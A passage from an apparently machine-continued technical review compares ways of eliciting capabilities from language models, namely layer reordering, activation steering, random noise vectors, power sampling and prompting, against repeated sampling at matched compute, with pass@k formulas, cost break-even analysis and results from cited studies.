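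The researchers tried to push the router away from the normal layer order, using Qwen3-8B on the easiest level. When they penalised it heavily for keeping layers, it corrected 6 wrong answers and made 43 right ones wrong. When they gave much more weight to the rarer labels, it corrected 4 and made 102 wrong. These changes made the router choose other programs, but it did not usefully predict which program each question needed.

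### One row in full

The results for Qwen3-8B on the easiest level show how much the kinds of score can differ. All the scores use the prompt with the solved example. The search score covers 2,000 questions, and the others cover the 500 of those that are test questions.

| What ran | Score | Who could get this score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal order, always taking the highest-scoring token | 48.2% | Anyone who can type the question |
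| Router's first choice | 48.2% | Someone with the weights |
| Five samples, at least one right | 54.0% | Anyone who can recognise a right answer |
| Router's top five programs, at least one right | 60.5% | Someone with the weights who can recognise a right answer |
| Search, at least one working program found | 88.5% | Someone with the answer key |

The first score shows what the model does reliably under narrow conditions, when it answers immediately and in at most 50 tokens. The second result is deployable but shows no gain over the first, because the model ran its layers in the normal order every time. The single fixed program is also deployable, and it also averaged 48.2%.

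The next two scores are pass@5, so they assume a checker, which mathematics questions seldom come with. For someone who does have a checker, the 6.5-point difference supports a modest form of the weights claim, that running five different programs works better than drawing five samples. If anything, the comparison favours sampling, since Westerhoff and colleagues tried three levels of randomness and reported the best result. But the difference doesn't show that the router understands the questions. Its top-five lists for all 500 test questions contained only eight different programs in total.

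The 88.5% supports the claim that, for most questions, some order of the layers produces the right answer. It doesn't show that the model could tell which one. It also isn't an upper limit on what reordering can do, as an oracle score would be if the search had covered every option. Of the questions that the normal order got wrong, the router's five best alternatives corrected 25.5%. The search had recorded one of these five programs as working for only 2.3% of those questions, so it had missed most of the programs that corrected them.

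### A short list of useful programs

The best evidence that reordering has a real effect comes from a test without a router. For each model and level, Westerhoff and colleagues ranked the programs by how many of 1,500 questions each had solved during the search, then ran the best ones on 500 other questions. The top five solved 43% of the new questions on average, compared with 37% for five samples from the unmodified model, and did better for every model at every level. A list of 100 programs solved 71%, while the normal order solved 28%.

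Because the researchers chose the programs on separate questions, luck on the test questions can't explain these figures. Format repair can't explain much of them either, since five of the six models almost always boxed their answers under this prompt. But the scores still assume a perfect checker, and the advantage could have more than one cause. The reordered models may reach correct answers that the normal order misses, or their answers may just vary more than repeated samples from the normal order do. When a reply is little more than a number in a box, five samples from a fairly confident model will often give the same number, while five different layer orders will probably not all agree.

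An experiment on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, shows how much varying the answers can by itself raise the chance that at least one is right. The researchers trained a router for Qwen3-8B. At least one of its top five programs was right on 62.5% of questions, compared with 43.9% for the normal order. But three of the five programs mostly gave the same letter whatever the question was, including one that answered C 76% of the time. When the researchers replaced the four reordered programs with the constant answers A, B, C and D, the score was 62.8%.

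Westerhoff and colleagues took 6,866 questions that the normal order got wrong and a program got right, and shuffled the answer options. The programs' accuracy fell from 94.2% to 17.7%, while the unmodified model's accuracy on the full test hardly changed, from 42.2% to 41.9%. Most of the programs the search had found for these questions had evidently made the model favour the position where the right answer happened to be.

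Mathematics questions have no options to shuffle, and a constant answer would rarely be right, so the same trick can't account for the whole result there. A comparable control would count a question as solved if either the model's own answer or one of the most common answers in the training questions was correct. If this control scored close to 43%, the layer order would explain little of the result.

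### Fragile corrections and near misses

Westerhoff and colleagues took programs that corrected a wrong mathematics answer with two or more edits and undid one edit at a time. This broke the correction in 45% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. The difficulty of the question made little difference.

If many corrections were lucky, we would expect this fragility, but a delicate, real computation could break just as easily. If the corrections were pure luck, with every program an independent draw, undoing an edit should break nearly all of them, yet a third to a half survived. That proportion is probably too high, because the researchers could check only reduced programs that the search had already tried, and the search tends to build on programs that worked. Still, it suggests that neighbouring programs have related effects.

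The second result is that the search found a correction for 63.7% of the wrong answers that were "related" to the right one and 40.6% of those that were unrelated. Another language model assigned these labels, counting an answer as related if, for example, it was close in value or had the wrong sign. Westerhoff and colleagues infer that the programs mostly make small adjustments to answers the model has nearly reached. That seems plausible, but random disturbances could produce the same pattern. If the right answer is 12, a small random change to the model's computation is more likely to produce it when the first answer was 13 than when it was 4,000. The "related" label was also broad, covering 88% of the wrong answers.

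### Fifty tokens and five samples

Because of the 50-token limit, these mathematics experiments mostly test whether reordering layers helps a model answer without writing out its working. That may be reasonable to study, but few users would impose such a limit on a hard problem. The limit can also hide what a model is able to do. On the hardest level, 75% of Qwen3-32B's replies ran out of tokens before reaching a boxed answer, and it scored 5.6%. A fixed program raised this to 12.6% by making the model answer first, which skipped the reasoning that would have helped it most. With 1,024 tokens and its layers in the normal order, the model scored 37.0%, although a third of its replies still had no boxed answer.

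The same thing happened on ASDiv, a set of simpler word problems. Li and colleagues report that their router raised Qwen2.5-3B from 49.5% to 78.1%. With the original prompt and 512 tokens, Westerhoff and colleagues got 89.8% from the unmodified model. Longer replies take more computation, so the comparison doesn't hold computation equal, but a user who wanted correct answers would probably try allowing longer replies before rearranging the layers.

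A second limit is that the search made many more attempts per question than sampling did. In the reproduction, the search tried 200 programs on each question. The original study doesn't state a number, but its released code tries 100. Both works report sampling results for at most five answers. In the Qwen3-8B row, both scores rely on an answer key, but the 88.5% comes from 200 attempts per question and the 54.0% from five.

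With 200 attempts per question, the search found a working program for about 78% of the questions that the normal order got wrong. By the pass@k formula, independent attempts would reach that figure even if each had only a 1 in 133 chance of being right, though real programs aren't independent.

The missing comparison is 200 samples per question from the unmodified model, with the same prompt, token limit and answer key. The result is hard to predict. Each additional sample from Qwen3-8B raised the score by only one or two points, so the score may level off far below 88.5%. Reordering would then be reaching answers that sampling doesn't. Or the score may keep climbing slowly for a long time. The 71% from the list of 100 programs also needs to be compared with the score from 100 samples, since it is currently compared with the score from a single attempt.

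## Comparing with sampling at equal compute

The layer-reordering search had many more attempts at each question than the sampling it was compared with. A fair comparison gives every method the same amount of computation, including what it uses to find its settings. This is difficult because an intervention often takes a lot of computation to find and almost none to use. Whether it takes less computation than sampling therefore depends on how often someone will use it.

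### What each answer costs

A model uses nearly all of its weights once for every token it reads or writes, and each use takes one multiplication and one addition. A model with N weights therefore needs about 2N operations per token. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, N is the number it uses. A seven-billion-weight model needs about 14 billion operations per token, or about 3.6 trillion for a 256-token answer.

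*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) gives a more detailed count for Llama2-7B of about 12.9 billion operations per token. Adding a steering vector at one layer takes 4,096 more operations, one for each number in the vector, which is an increase of about 0.00003%.

A steering prompt takes more compute, mostly when the model reads the input. If the question is 20 tokens long, a 100-token steering prompt accounts for about 84% of the compute used to read the input. It adds 0.41% to the compute for each answer token. A service that puts the same prompt before every question can process it once and store the result.

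*On representation steering* (Wu, 2025) criticises researchers for calling steering efficient without calculating how much it saves. The table gives Wu's estimates for a seven-billion-parameter model with a context of about 4,000 tokens.

| Method | Extra memory | Extra computation per answer token |
|---|---|---|
| 100-token steering prompt | 2.5% | 0.06% |
| Steering vector | 0.02% | 0.0002% |
| Small trained adapter | 0.39% | 0.003% |
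| Trained edit to the prompt's activations only | 0.39% | About 0 |

Wu's formulas, text and tables don't fully agree, so these figures are only rough. They still support Wu's main point that a vector uses far less computation than a prompt, but both use so little compared with generating the answer that the difference hardly matters.

Operation counts can understate the delay from steering, because the software has to interrupt its normal calculation to add the vector. *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) measured this delay in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, using a 1.5-billion-weight model on one graphics processor. The steering vectors contained only zeros, so the answers stayed the same length.

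| Steering | Speed with many requests, long answers | Speed with one request, short answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7,563 tokens per second | 67.8 tokens per second |
| One layer | 4.2% slower | 10.6% slower |
| All 28 layers | 6.5% slower | 21.3% slower |
| Three vectors at all layers | 9.4% slower | 34.4% slower |

The slowdown would probably be smaller in a larger model, where each layer takes longer to run. The choice of software matters much more. With many long requests, an older steering library called repeng produced 317 tokens per second, while vLLM without steering was about 24 times as fast. If an evaluator steers with repeng, samples with vLLM and gives both methods the same running time, sampling will get about 24 answers for each steered one, and the comparison will mostly measure the difference in software speed.

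Tests with zero vectors also can't show how steering changes the length of answers. Xu and colleagues report that a vector meant to stop a model from overthinking cut tokens by 40% and improved accuracy. Another vector could make answers longer, so the evaluator should count tokens rather than answers when comparing compute.

Comparing methods by their number of answers can mislead even without steering. *Alpha Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that write each answer over several passes. With the same total number of passes, using sixteen per answer solved more problems than using four per answer to produce four times as many answers.

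### The cost of finding a setting

Making a vector by averaging activations takes little computation. Reading 200 example prompts of 100 tokens each takes about as much as writing 78 answers of 256 tokens. Training a vector takes more. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) reports about 666 trillion operations for one method, enough for a seven-billion-weight model to write about 186 such answers. The reinforcement learning in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* took far more computation, with 2,048 attempts in every training step.

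The evaluator usually also has to find which layer to steer and how strongly. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes the traditional way to find the strength as an exhaustive search in which the model generates complete answers at each setting. It proposes predicting whether steering will work before the model finishes an answer.

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, measured how long such searches take. "Rank-1" steering means steering with a single vector. They tried to give three models each of 20 styles, such as humorous, nautical or obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge. To build the vectors for one style, they had a model answer 100 questions under five pairs of contrasting prompts, for a total of 1,000 answers. In each trial of the search, the steered model answered another 100 questions, and a second model scored the answers for style and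 coherence.

Testing every layer of Llama-3.3-70B at nine strengths would take about 720 trials, or 72,000 answers. Robertson and colleagues allowed 50 trials and used an algorithm that chooses each setting based on earlier results. The algorithm took an average of 13.7 trials to reach 95% of the best score found in the run. They also measured, before any steering, how closely the directions from the example pairs agreed at each layer. When they searched only the 15 layers with the most agreement, the average fell to 8.2 trials, and the best score hardly changed. But restricting the search noticeably lowered the score in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and style, by 10.8 points out of 100 in the worst case.

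But an evaluator can't budget for 8.2 trials, because she learns what 95% of the best score is only when the search ends. The final scores are also slightly too high, since they come from the same 100 questions used to choose the setting. These experiments are about style, and a search for better problem-solving might take longer because the scores are noisier. If a model gets about half of 100 questions right, chance alone moves its score by about five points either way, so the evaluator would need many more questions to find a setting that raises the score by three points.

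One trial on Llama-3.3-70B took about five minutes on two processors, so 50 trials for one style took about eight processor-hours. The checker took roughly another half minute to score each trial, which added about a tenth to the running time.

### Spreading the search over its uses

Suppose an evaluator tries 50 steering settings on 200 practice questions, which takes 10,000 answers, and then tests the best setting on 1,000 new questions. The search used enough compute to generate ten extra samples for every test question, so each steered answer should be compared with eleven ordinary ones. If a company later uses the same setting a million times, the search adds only a hundredth of an answer to each use.

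| Number of uses | Cost per use, in ordinary answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,001 |
| 1,000 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.01 |

So "matched compute" means little unless the evaluator also states a number of uses. Write F for the one-off cost of fitting and searching, s for the cost of a steered answer, and M for the number of uses, with all costs measured in ordinary answers. Each use then costs s + F/M. Suppose sampling needs k answers to do equally well, and checking each one costs c. Sampling then costs k(1 + c) per use, and steering is cheaper when

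M > F / (k(1 + c) − s)

With F = 10,000, s = 1 and no compute spent on checking, steering breaks even with five samples per use after 2,500 uses, and with eleven samples per use after 1,000. If k(1 + c) is no larger than s, steering always takes more total compute than sampling. If no number of samples does as well as steering, there is no break-even point.

The right value of M depends on who might use the intervention. A thief who wants one program would have to run the whole search for a single use, and would often do better to draw more samples. A company can spread the search compute over all its customers. With open weights, one person can run the search and publish the vector, layer and strength, and everyone else needs compute only for the steered answers. It is therefore prudent to assume a large M when evaluating the safety of an open-weight model.

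Sampling also has settings to tune, such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) examines how results depend on temperature. If the evaluator tunes the steering strength but leaves the temperature at its default, the comparison favours steering. Trying five temperatures on the 200 practice questions would take 1,000 answers, a tenth of the compute used for the steering search.

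### Comparing like with like

When a steered result is compared with a sampling result at equal compute, both also need the same kind of checker. The comparison is unfair if only one method can use the correct answers.

| Steered result | Fair comparison at the same total cost |
|---|---|
| One answer, with the setting chosen in advance | One sample, or a vote over as many samples as the budget allows |
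| A vote over K interventions | A vote over K samples |
| Best of K interventions, chosen by tests the user has | Best of K samples, chosen by the same tests |
| Best of K interventions, chosen with the answer key | pass@K |

These comparisons can give very different results. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time. Its pass@10 is 97%, but a vote over many samples will nearly always pick the wrong answer. An evaluator would greatly underrate steering by comparing a single steered answer with pass@10, and greatly overrate it by comparing the best of ten interventions, picked using the answer key, with a vote. The reordering experiments at least compared five layer orders with five samples and used the same checker for both.

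To measure pass@k, the evaluator draws n samples for a question, where n is at least k, and counts the number c that are correct. (This c is a count, not the checking cost above.) The standard formula, from work by Mark Chen and colleagues in 2021, is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose 2 of 10 samples are correct and k is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten samples, and 56 of them leave out both correct ones. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 77.8%.

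Putting the observed success rate into the earlier formula gives too low a figure on average. With the observed rate of 20%, it gives 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup> = 67.2%. To see the bias, suppose each answer has a 50% chance of being right, so that the true pass@2 is 75%, and the evaluator draws two samples. There is a 25% chance that neither is correct, a 50% chance that one is, and a 25% chance that both are. The earlier formula gives 0%, 75% and 100% in these three cases, for a weighted average of 62.5%. The standard formula gives 0%, 100% and 100%, for a weighted average of 75%.

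The evaluator also has to calculate pass@k for each question before averaging. If a model always solves half of the questions and never solves the others, its pass@10 is 50%. Putting its overall accuracy of 50% into the formula would give 99.9%.

On multiple-choice tests, pass@k rises quickly with k even if the model's answers are random. With four options, at least one of ten random guesses is right with probability 1 − 0.75<sup>10</sup>, or 94%. So an evaluator who uses the answer key to pick the best of ten steering vectors for each question learns almost nothing from a score of 94%.

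### What repeated sampling finds in unchanged models

Repeated sampling can recover a lot of capability from a model without changing its internals. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

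A model with that many attempts might reach some right answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on 25 simple word problems that the base model solved, but on fewer than 5% of its attempts. For 24 of them, at least one attempt contained correct reasoning from start to finish. The same was true of five of six problems from a much harder contest, with one ambiguous case left out. They also saw the same crossover in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is nearly impossible.

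These results matter for steering because a vector that gets a base model to solve a hard problem may only be raising the frequency of an answer the model already produces once in a hundred attempts. Sampling alone would then support the network claim, and we wouldn't have to worry about what a vector might have supplied. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts isn't reliable in Harding and Sharadin's sense, but it may be reliable if it is allowed several hundred attempts and given a test suite to choose among them.

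In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) try to get the better answers in a single reply, without a checker. Their method, power sampling, aims to draw each complete answer x in proportion to p(x)<sup>α</sup>, where p(x) is the probability the model gives x and α is greater than 1, so that likely answers become even more likely.

Sampling at a low temperature also favours likely text, but it adjusts probabilities one token at a time, so its results can differ from those of power sampling. Suppose an answer can begin with A or B. One complete answer begins with A and has a probability of 0.4. Three begin with B, and each has a probability of 0.2. Ordinary sampling starts with A 40% of the time. Power sampling with α = 2 squares the probability of each complete answer. This gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so it starts with A 57% of the time. Low-temperature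 sampling with the same exponent squares the total probability of each first token. This gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 0.6² = 0.36, so it starts with A only 31% of the time, even though the most likely complete answer begins with A.

Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du use an approximation. The model writes a block of text. The algorithm then picks a random point in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps or discards the new version by a rule that favours probable text. After several rewrites, the model writes the next block. Karan and Du report that, on several tests, single answers produced this way by base models were nearly as good as those from models trained by reinforcement learning, and that the base models' answers were better on programming problems outside that training.

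But one of these answers costs much more than an ordinary one. Suppose an answer has 16 blocks and the algorithm attempts ten rewrites after each. A rewrite replaces, on average, half of the text so far, so the model writes

16 + 10 × (1 + 2 + … + 16)/2 = 696

blocks to produce an answer of 16. At equal compute, the fair comparison is a vote over about 44 ordinary samples. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, also call the original algorithm expensive, and save computation by concentrating the rewrites on places where the model is uncertain. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy from a different algorithm that runs 7 to 40 times faster.

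The gains don't appear everywhere. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested power sampling at these settings, with α = 4, on contest problems using a four-billion-parameter base model.

| Problems | Always the likeliest token | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 13.33% | 9.58% | 13.75% |
| AIME 2022–2024 (90 problems) | 11.11% | 10.00% | 10.00% |

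Always choosing the most likely token did about as well as power sampling, with a small fraction of the compute. Power sampling also raised the share of replies with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and roughly doubled the share that ended in repetition. These results come from one small model on very hard problems, so they don't refute Karan and Du's results on other tests, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that power sampling will help.

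### Steering and noise against temperature

A more direct way to compare steering with sampling is to produce several different answers with each and count how many problems each solves at least once. *Test-time Diverse Reasoning by Riemannian Activation Steering* (Ho Khanh, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called SPREAD. The model writes several answers in parallel, and at four points during generation the algorithm computes vectors that push the answers' activations away from one another, then adds them to the activations of later tokens. SPREAD uses no labels, and computing the vectors takes less than two seconds even for 32 answers from a very wide model.

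Ho Khanh and colleagues tested two small models at five temperatures, with the same number of answers for each method. The table gives each method's best score.

| Model and test | SPREAD | Temperature sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, AIME24 | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH500 | 57.6% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, OlympiadBench | 30.8% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, AIME24 | 26.7% | 23.3% |
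| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, MATH500 | 85.4% | 84.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, OlympiadBench | 52.3% | 51.0% |

SPREAD is slightly ahead in every row. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so each gap there is a difference of one problem. SPREAD was also run at two strengths for each temperature, so its best score is the highest of ten results, while sampling's is the highest of five. Even if the methods were equally good, the best of ten noisy scores would usually beat the best of five. Since Ho Khanh and colleagues used only one random seed, the results are compatible with a small benefit or none.

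Random vectors have produced a larger gain. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) added 20 random vectors after the prompt, as though they were tokens, and drew new ones for each answer. The method needs access to the weights. With 16 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, random vectors combined with ordinary sampling solved 11 of the 30 AIME24 problems, while ordinary sampling alone solved six. Changing the sampling temperature didn't close the gap.

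A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely but never changes which token is most likely. The random vectors do change how tokens rank, mostly near the start of the answer, so the model follows different lines of reasoning. They also reduced accuracy less. Raising the temperature to 2 cut single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 to 20.77%, compared with 73.30% for random vectors at a temperature of 1.

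In a much larger test, the researchers took 32,737 problems that a seven-billion-parameter model had solved at most once in four ordinary attempts. With eight new attempts per problem, ordinary sampling solved 23.75% at least once, and sampling with random vectors solved 49.68%. This selection favours the random vectors because ordinary sampling had already done badly on these problems. A fairer test would use all the problems, or also select some on which the random vectors had failed.

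The same researchers replaced the trained vectors in three published methods with random ones, and accuracy on MATH-500 either fell slightly or rose. In one method it rose from 72.33% to 75.13%. So if a steering vector beats temperature sampling on pass@k, it may do so because it disturbs the model in a useful way, not because it contains information about the task. Running the random-direction control with the same number of attempts can test this.

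Adding random noise to a model's activations doesn't always help. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) tested this on several existing models that do their intermediate reasoning in activations instead of words. The noise changed the answer on a fifth to a half of the questions. But the chance of at least one right answer in 16 was at most five points above the score of a single answer without noise, and voting never beat that single answer. *GTS* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the noise's strength, since weak noise explores too few alternatives and strong noise disrupts the reasoning. It trains a small network to choose the noise.

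Varying the text can produce some of the same variety as steering. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that, in two small models, starting answers with different first tokens gave a higher pass@k than raising the temperature, especially for 8 to 32 attempts. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) reports that varying the prompt's wording between samples raised pass@100 by 2.6% over the best result from a fixed prompt at any temperature tested. If K different prompts solve as many problems as K different steering vectors, with the same checker and budget, getting that result doesn't require access to the activations.

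## Comparing with text prompting

In the layer-reordering experiments, adding one solved example to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-3B's score more than the router or the best fixed layer order did. An evaluator who has found a working intervention should therefore put as much effort into the prompt as into the intervention before comparing the two.

### What a fair prompt baseline needs

Suppose a researcher tried 50 steering settings on 200 practice questions. She should also try 50 prompts on the same questions and fix the best one before the test, just as she fixes the best setting. A language model can draft the prompts, so this needn't take much of her time. If she built the steering vector from solved examples, she should include some of those examples in the prompt too. Otherwise, the vector may do better only because it was built with more information.

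The prompt should also let the model write out its working, with a token limit that leaves room to finish, unless the claim is about answering immediately. Both methods need the same answer format and scoring program. She should count replies that the program can't read separately from wrong answers, because a single accuracy figure combines failures of format with failures of ability.

Finally, she should run the prompt and the vector together. If the vector adds 40 points to a weak prompt but nothing to a good one, the good prompt probably brings out the same ability, so a user can get it by prompting alone. If the vector still adds 20 points to the best prompt she could find, it does something that her prompts did not.

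### Getting a concept into an answer

The best-known comparison is by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and tried to make two Gemma models, with about two and nine billion weights, bring each concept into their answers to unrelated instructions. A second model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

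overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

It is zero if any of the three is zero, so a fluent essay about the bridge that ignores the instruction gets nothing.

Prompting averaged 0.894 out of 2, and the fine-tuning methods averaged between 0.615 and 0.741. The best steering method, a trained vector called ReFT-r1, averaged 0.543. Steering with the usual vector, a difference between average activations, averaged 0.239, and steering with features from a sparse autoencoder averaged 0.165.

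The design favoured steering in one important way. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions and tested the best strength on five others. They did not tune the prompt, which another language model wrote from the concept. Prompting still performed better, and at the one layer they tested in both models, its lead over ReFT-r1 was twice as large in the larger model.

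Jørgensen and Hansen argue in *Steering LLMs?* (2026) that these results understate what sparse autoencoders can do. Using a supervised method to choose and label the features, they got close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a common way of training a small adapter. But LoRA's average was only 0.615, so prompting is still well ahead.

### Steering that imitates a prompt

A prompt also changes a model's activations. To measure this change, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, had a model write a reply with a steering prompt, ran the same reply through the model without the prompt, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The prompt changed the activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector changes them by the same amount at every token.

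Their method lets the strength vary with the activation h at each token:

h → h + α · max(0, h·w + b) · z

Here z is the steering vector, α sets the overall strength, and training chooses z, w and b. If b = −1, a token with h·w = 2.5 has 1.5αz added to its activation, and a token with h·w = 0.5 has nothing added. One version applies this steering at every layer and is trained to make the steered activations match those the prompt produces.

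They tested it on three personas: evil, sycophantic (flattering the user) and prone to making things up. The table shows how strongly the replies expressed each persona, out of 100. They set the steering strength so that the steered replies were as coherent as the prompted ones.

| Model | Difference between averages, one layer | Imitation of the prompt, all layers | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.9 | 92.5 | 91.5 |
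| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8 | 83.9 | 71.6 |

The two Llama differences are too small to mean much, but the Qwen difference is substantial. It is still poor evidence that steering can elicit something prompts can't, because Heyman and Vandeputte trained the method only on replies where a prompt had succeeded. Steering made the model do more consistently what it already did some of the time when prompted.

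The same method also beat prompting on the AxBench score, by 0.871 to 0.731 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.120 to 1.075 on the larger. But the method was trained on 72 examples per concept, with replies from a much stronger model, while the prompt contained only an instruction. A prompt that included a few of those replies as examples would have made the comparison fairer.

The overall score also doesn't show which component scores fell. A reply that scores 2 for the concept, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency gets 3/(1/2 + 1 + 1/2) = 1.5, the same as a reply that scores 1 for the concept and 2 for both relevance and fluency. Steering can therefore make up for lower relevance by expressing the concept more strongly. Heyman and Vandeputte report that their gains came from stronger expression of the concept, and that relevance fell noticeably on the smaller model.

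Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, looked for such side effects more widely. They compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and measured changes in fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. On 50 concepts with the smaller model, the imitation method raised the concept score more than a prompt did (1.31 points compared with 0.96), but it also lowered relevance more (0.48 points compared with 0.11).

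They then averaged eleven side effects, each rescaled to its own range. Any activation steering method that expressed the concept more than the prompt did also caused more damage on this average. This doesn't establish that prompting is better, because the imitation method did express the concept more, and a user who cares mainly about the concept could reasonably choose it. Weighting the eleven side effects equally is also only one possible choice. But a higher concept score alone clearly doesn't make a method better overall.

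### Using both at once

Heyman and Vandeputte also tested the prompt and the vector together on instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of sections in the answer. The table shows the share of instructions followed with a version of their method that steers at one layer and learns from the text of successful replies.

| Model | Neither | Steering | Prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
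| Phi-3-mini | 11.9% | 62.8% | 72.5% | 89.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.6% | 54.9% | 66.8% | 83.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.8% | 62.7% | 61.8% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.4% | 66.1% | 85.7% | 93.1% |

Steering alone beat the prompt in only one of the four models, by less than a point, but adding steering to the prompt helped in all four. Part of steering's disadvantage came from the kinds of instruction tested. Five of the twelve include a detail, such as how many sections to write, and a single vector for "multiple sections" can't specify the number. Without those five, steering alone beat the prompt in two models.

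The gains from using both are large, between 7 and 24 points, and coherence fell by at most 6 points out of 100. This is good evidence that the models could follow many instructions they had not been following, but it doesn't show that a vector was necessary. An evaluator would also want to try repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt, or adding an example of a correctly formatted answer.

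Attention boosting, which Guardieiro and colleagues proposed in 2025, also works with a prompt. When a model moves information between tokens, it gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Attention boosting multiplies the weights on the instruction's tokens by a constant, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1 again. If the instruction has 10% of the weight and the constant is 5, its share becomes 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or 36%. Guardieiro and colleagues report that this controls the model better than prompting alone or steering vectors. Since the method does nothing without an instruction to boost, its success suggests that the model could already follow the instruction but was giving it too little weight.

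### What stronger control can cost

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether steered models answered questions correctly. Goodfire's Auto Steer tool takes a description such as "be funny" and chooses which sparse-autoencoder features to change and by how much. Sprejer and colleagues used it for 14 behaviours while two Llama models reasoned through 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Another model rated each reply for the behaviour and for coherence, on scales up to 5.

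| Model and measure | No instruction | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| 8B, coherence | 4.57 | 4.63 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| 8B, correct answers | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| 70B, behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| 70B, coherence | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| 70B, correct answers | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed the behaviour more than the prompt did, but it also greatly reduced accuracy. When steered to be "educational", the 8B model answered only 24.7% of the questions correctly, about the same as guessing.

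The prompt hardly changed the behaviour, adding 0.20 points on the smaller model and 0.02 on the larger, so it was a very weak baseline for Auto Steer. One reason is that several behaviours, such as being professional, already scored close to 5 without any instruction. But humour scored only 1.0, and some prompt can very likely get a 70-billion-weight model to make jokes while it answers a question.

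The drop in accuracy is also ambiguous, because Sprejer and colleagues counted a reply as wrong if it lacked the required marker before the answer. They found that replies without the marker were usually incoherent, so the steering clearly made the output less useful. But some of the 20-point drop on the 8B model may come from answers the scoring program couldn't read rather than from lost knowledge.

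Auto Steer also set the steering strength automatically, and a lower strength might have done less harm. Before looking for one, an evaluator has to decide how much harm she will accept.

### Setting a limit on the damage

*How Far Can You Steer?* makes this decision part of the method. It covers four models with seven or eight billion weights and seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, with steering both towards and away from each behaviour. That gives 56 cases. The procedure has three steps:

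1. Choose the layer where steering changes the behaviour most, using one set of questions about the behaviour.
2. At that layer, choose the strength with the largest effect, among those that keep the loss on three general tests within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points.
3. Fix both choices and measure the behaviour and the three tests again on new questions.

To be cautious, the procedure applies the limit to the bottom of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy, which must stay within the limit on all three tests. If accuracy falls by 1 point and the interval runs from −2.6 to +0.6, the steering strength passes the 3-point limit but not the 1-point limit. If no useful strength passes, the procedure leaves the model unsteered.

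The change in behaviour carried over to new questions almost completely, but staying within the limit was harder. The average gain in the probability of the intended answer was 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on the new ones.

| Limit on loss | Cases where the procedure chose to steer | Passed both checks on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
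| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

Under the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 steered cases kept their effect on behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the limit. Some of the other 15 may have failed because of statistical noise. Suppose a vector changes whether the model is right on 5% of 1,500 questions, with as many gains as losses. The true loss is zero, but the interval for the change in accuracy still extends about 1.96 × √(0.05/1500), or 1.1 points, below zero, so the vector fails. An evaluator who wants a 1-point limit needs more than 1,500 questions.

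The controls support the claim that the effects came from the specific vectors used. Random vectors of the same length and vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels both had almost no effect on the behaviours. A stricter control used random vectors scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. These also had almost no effect.

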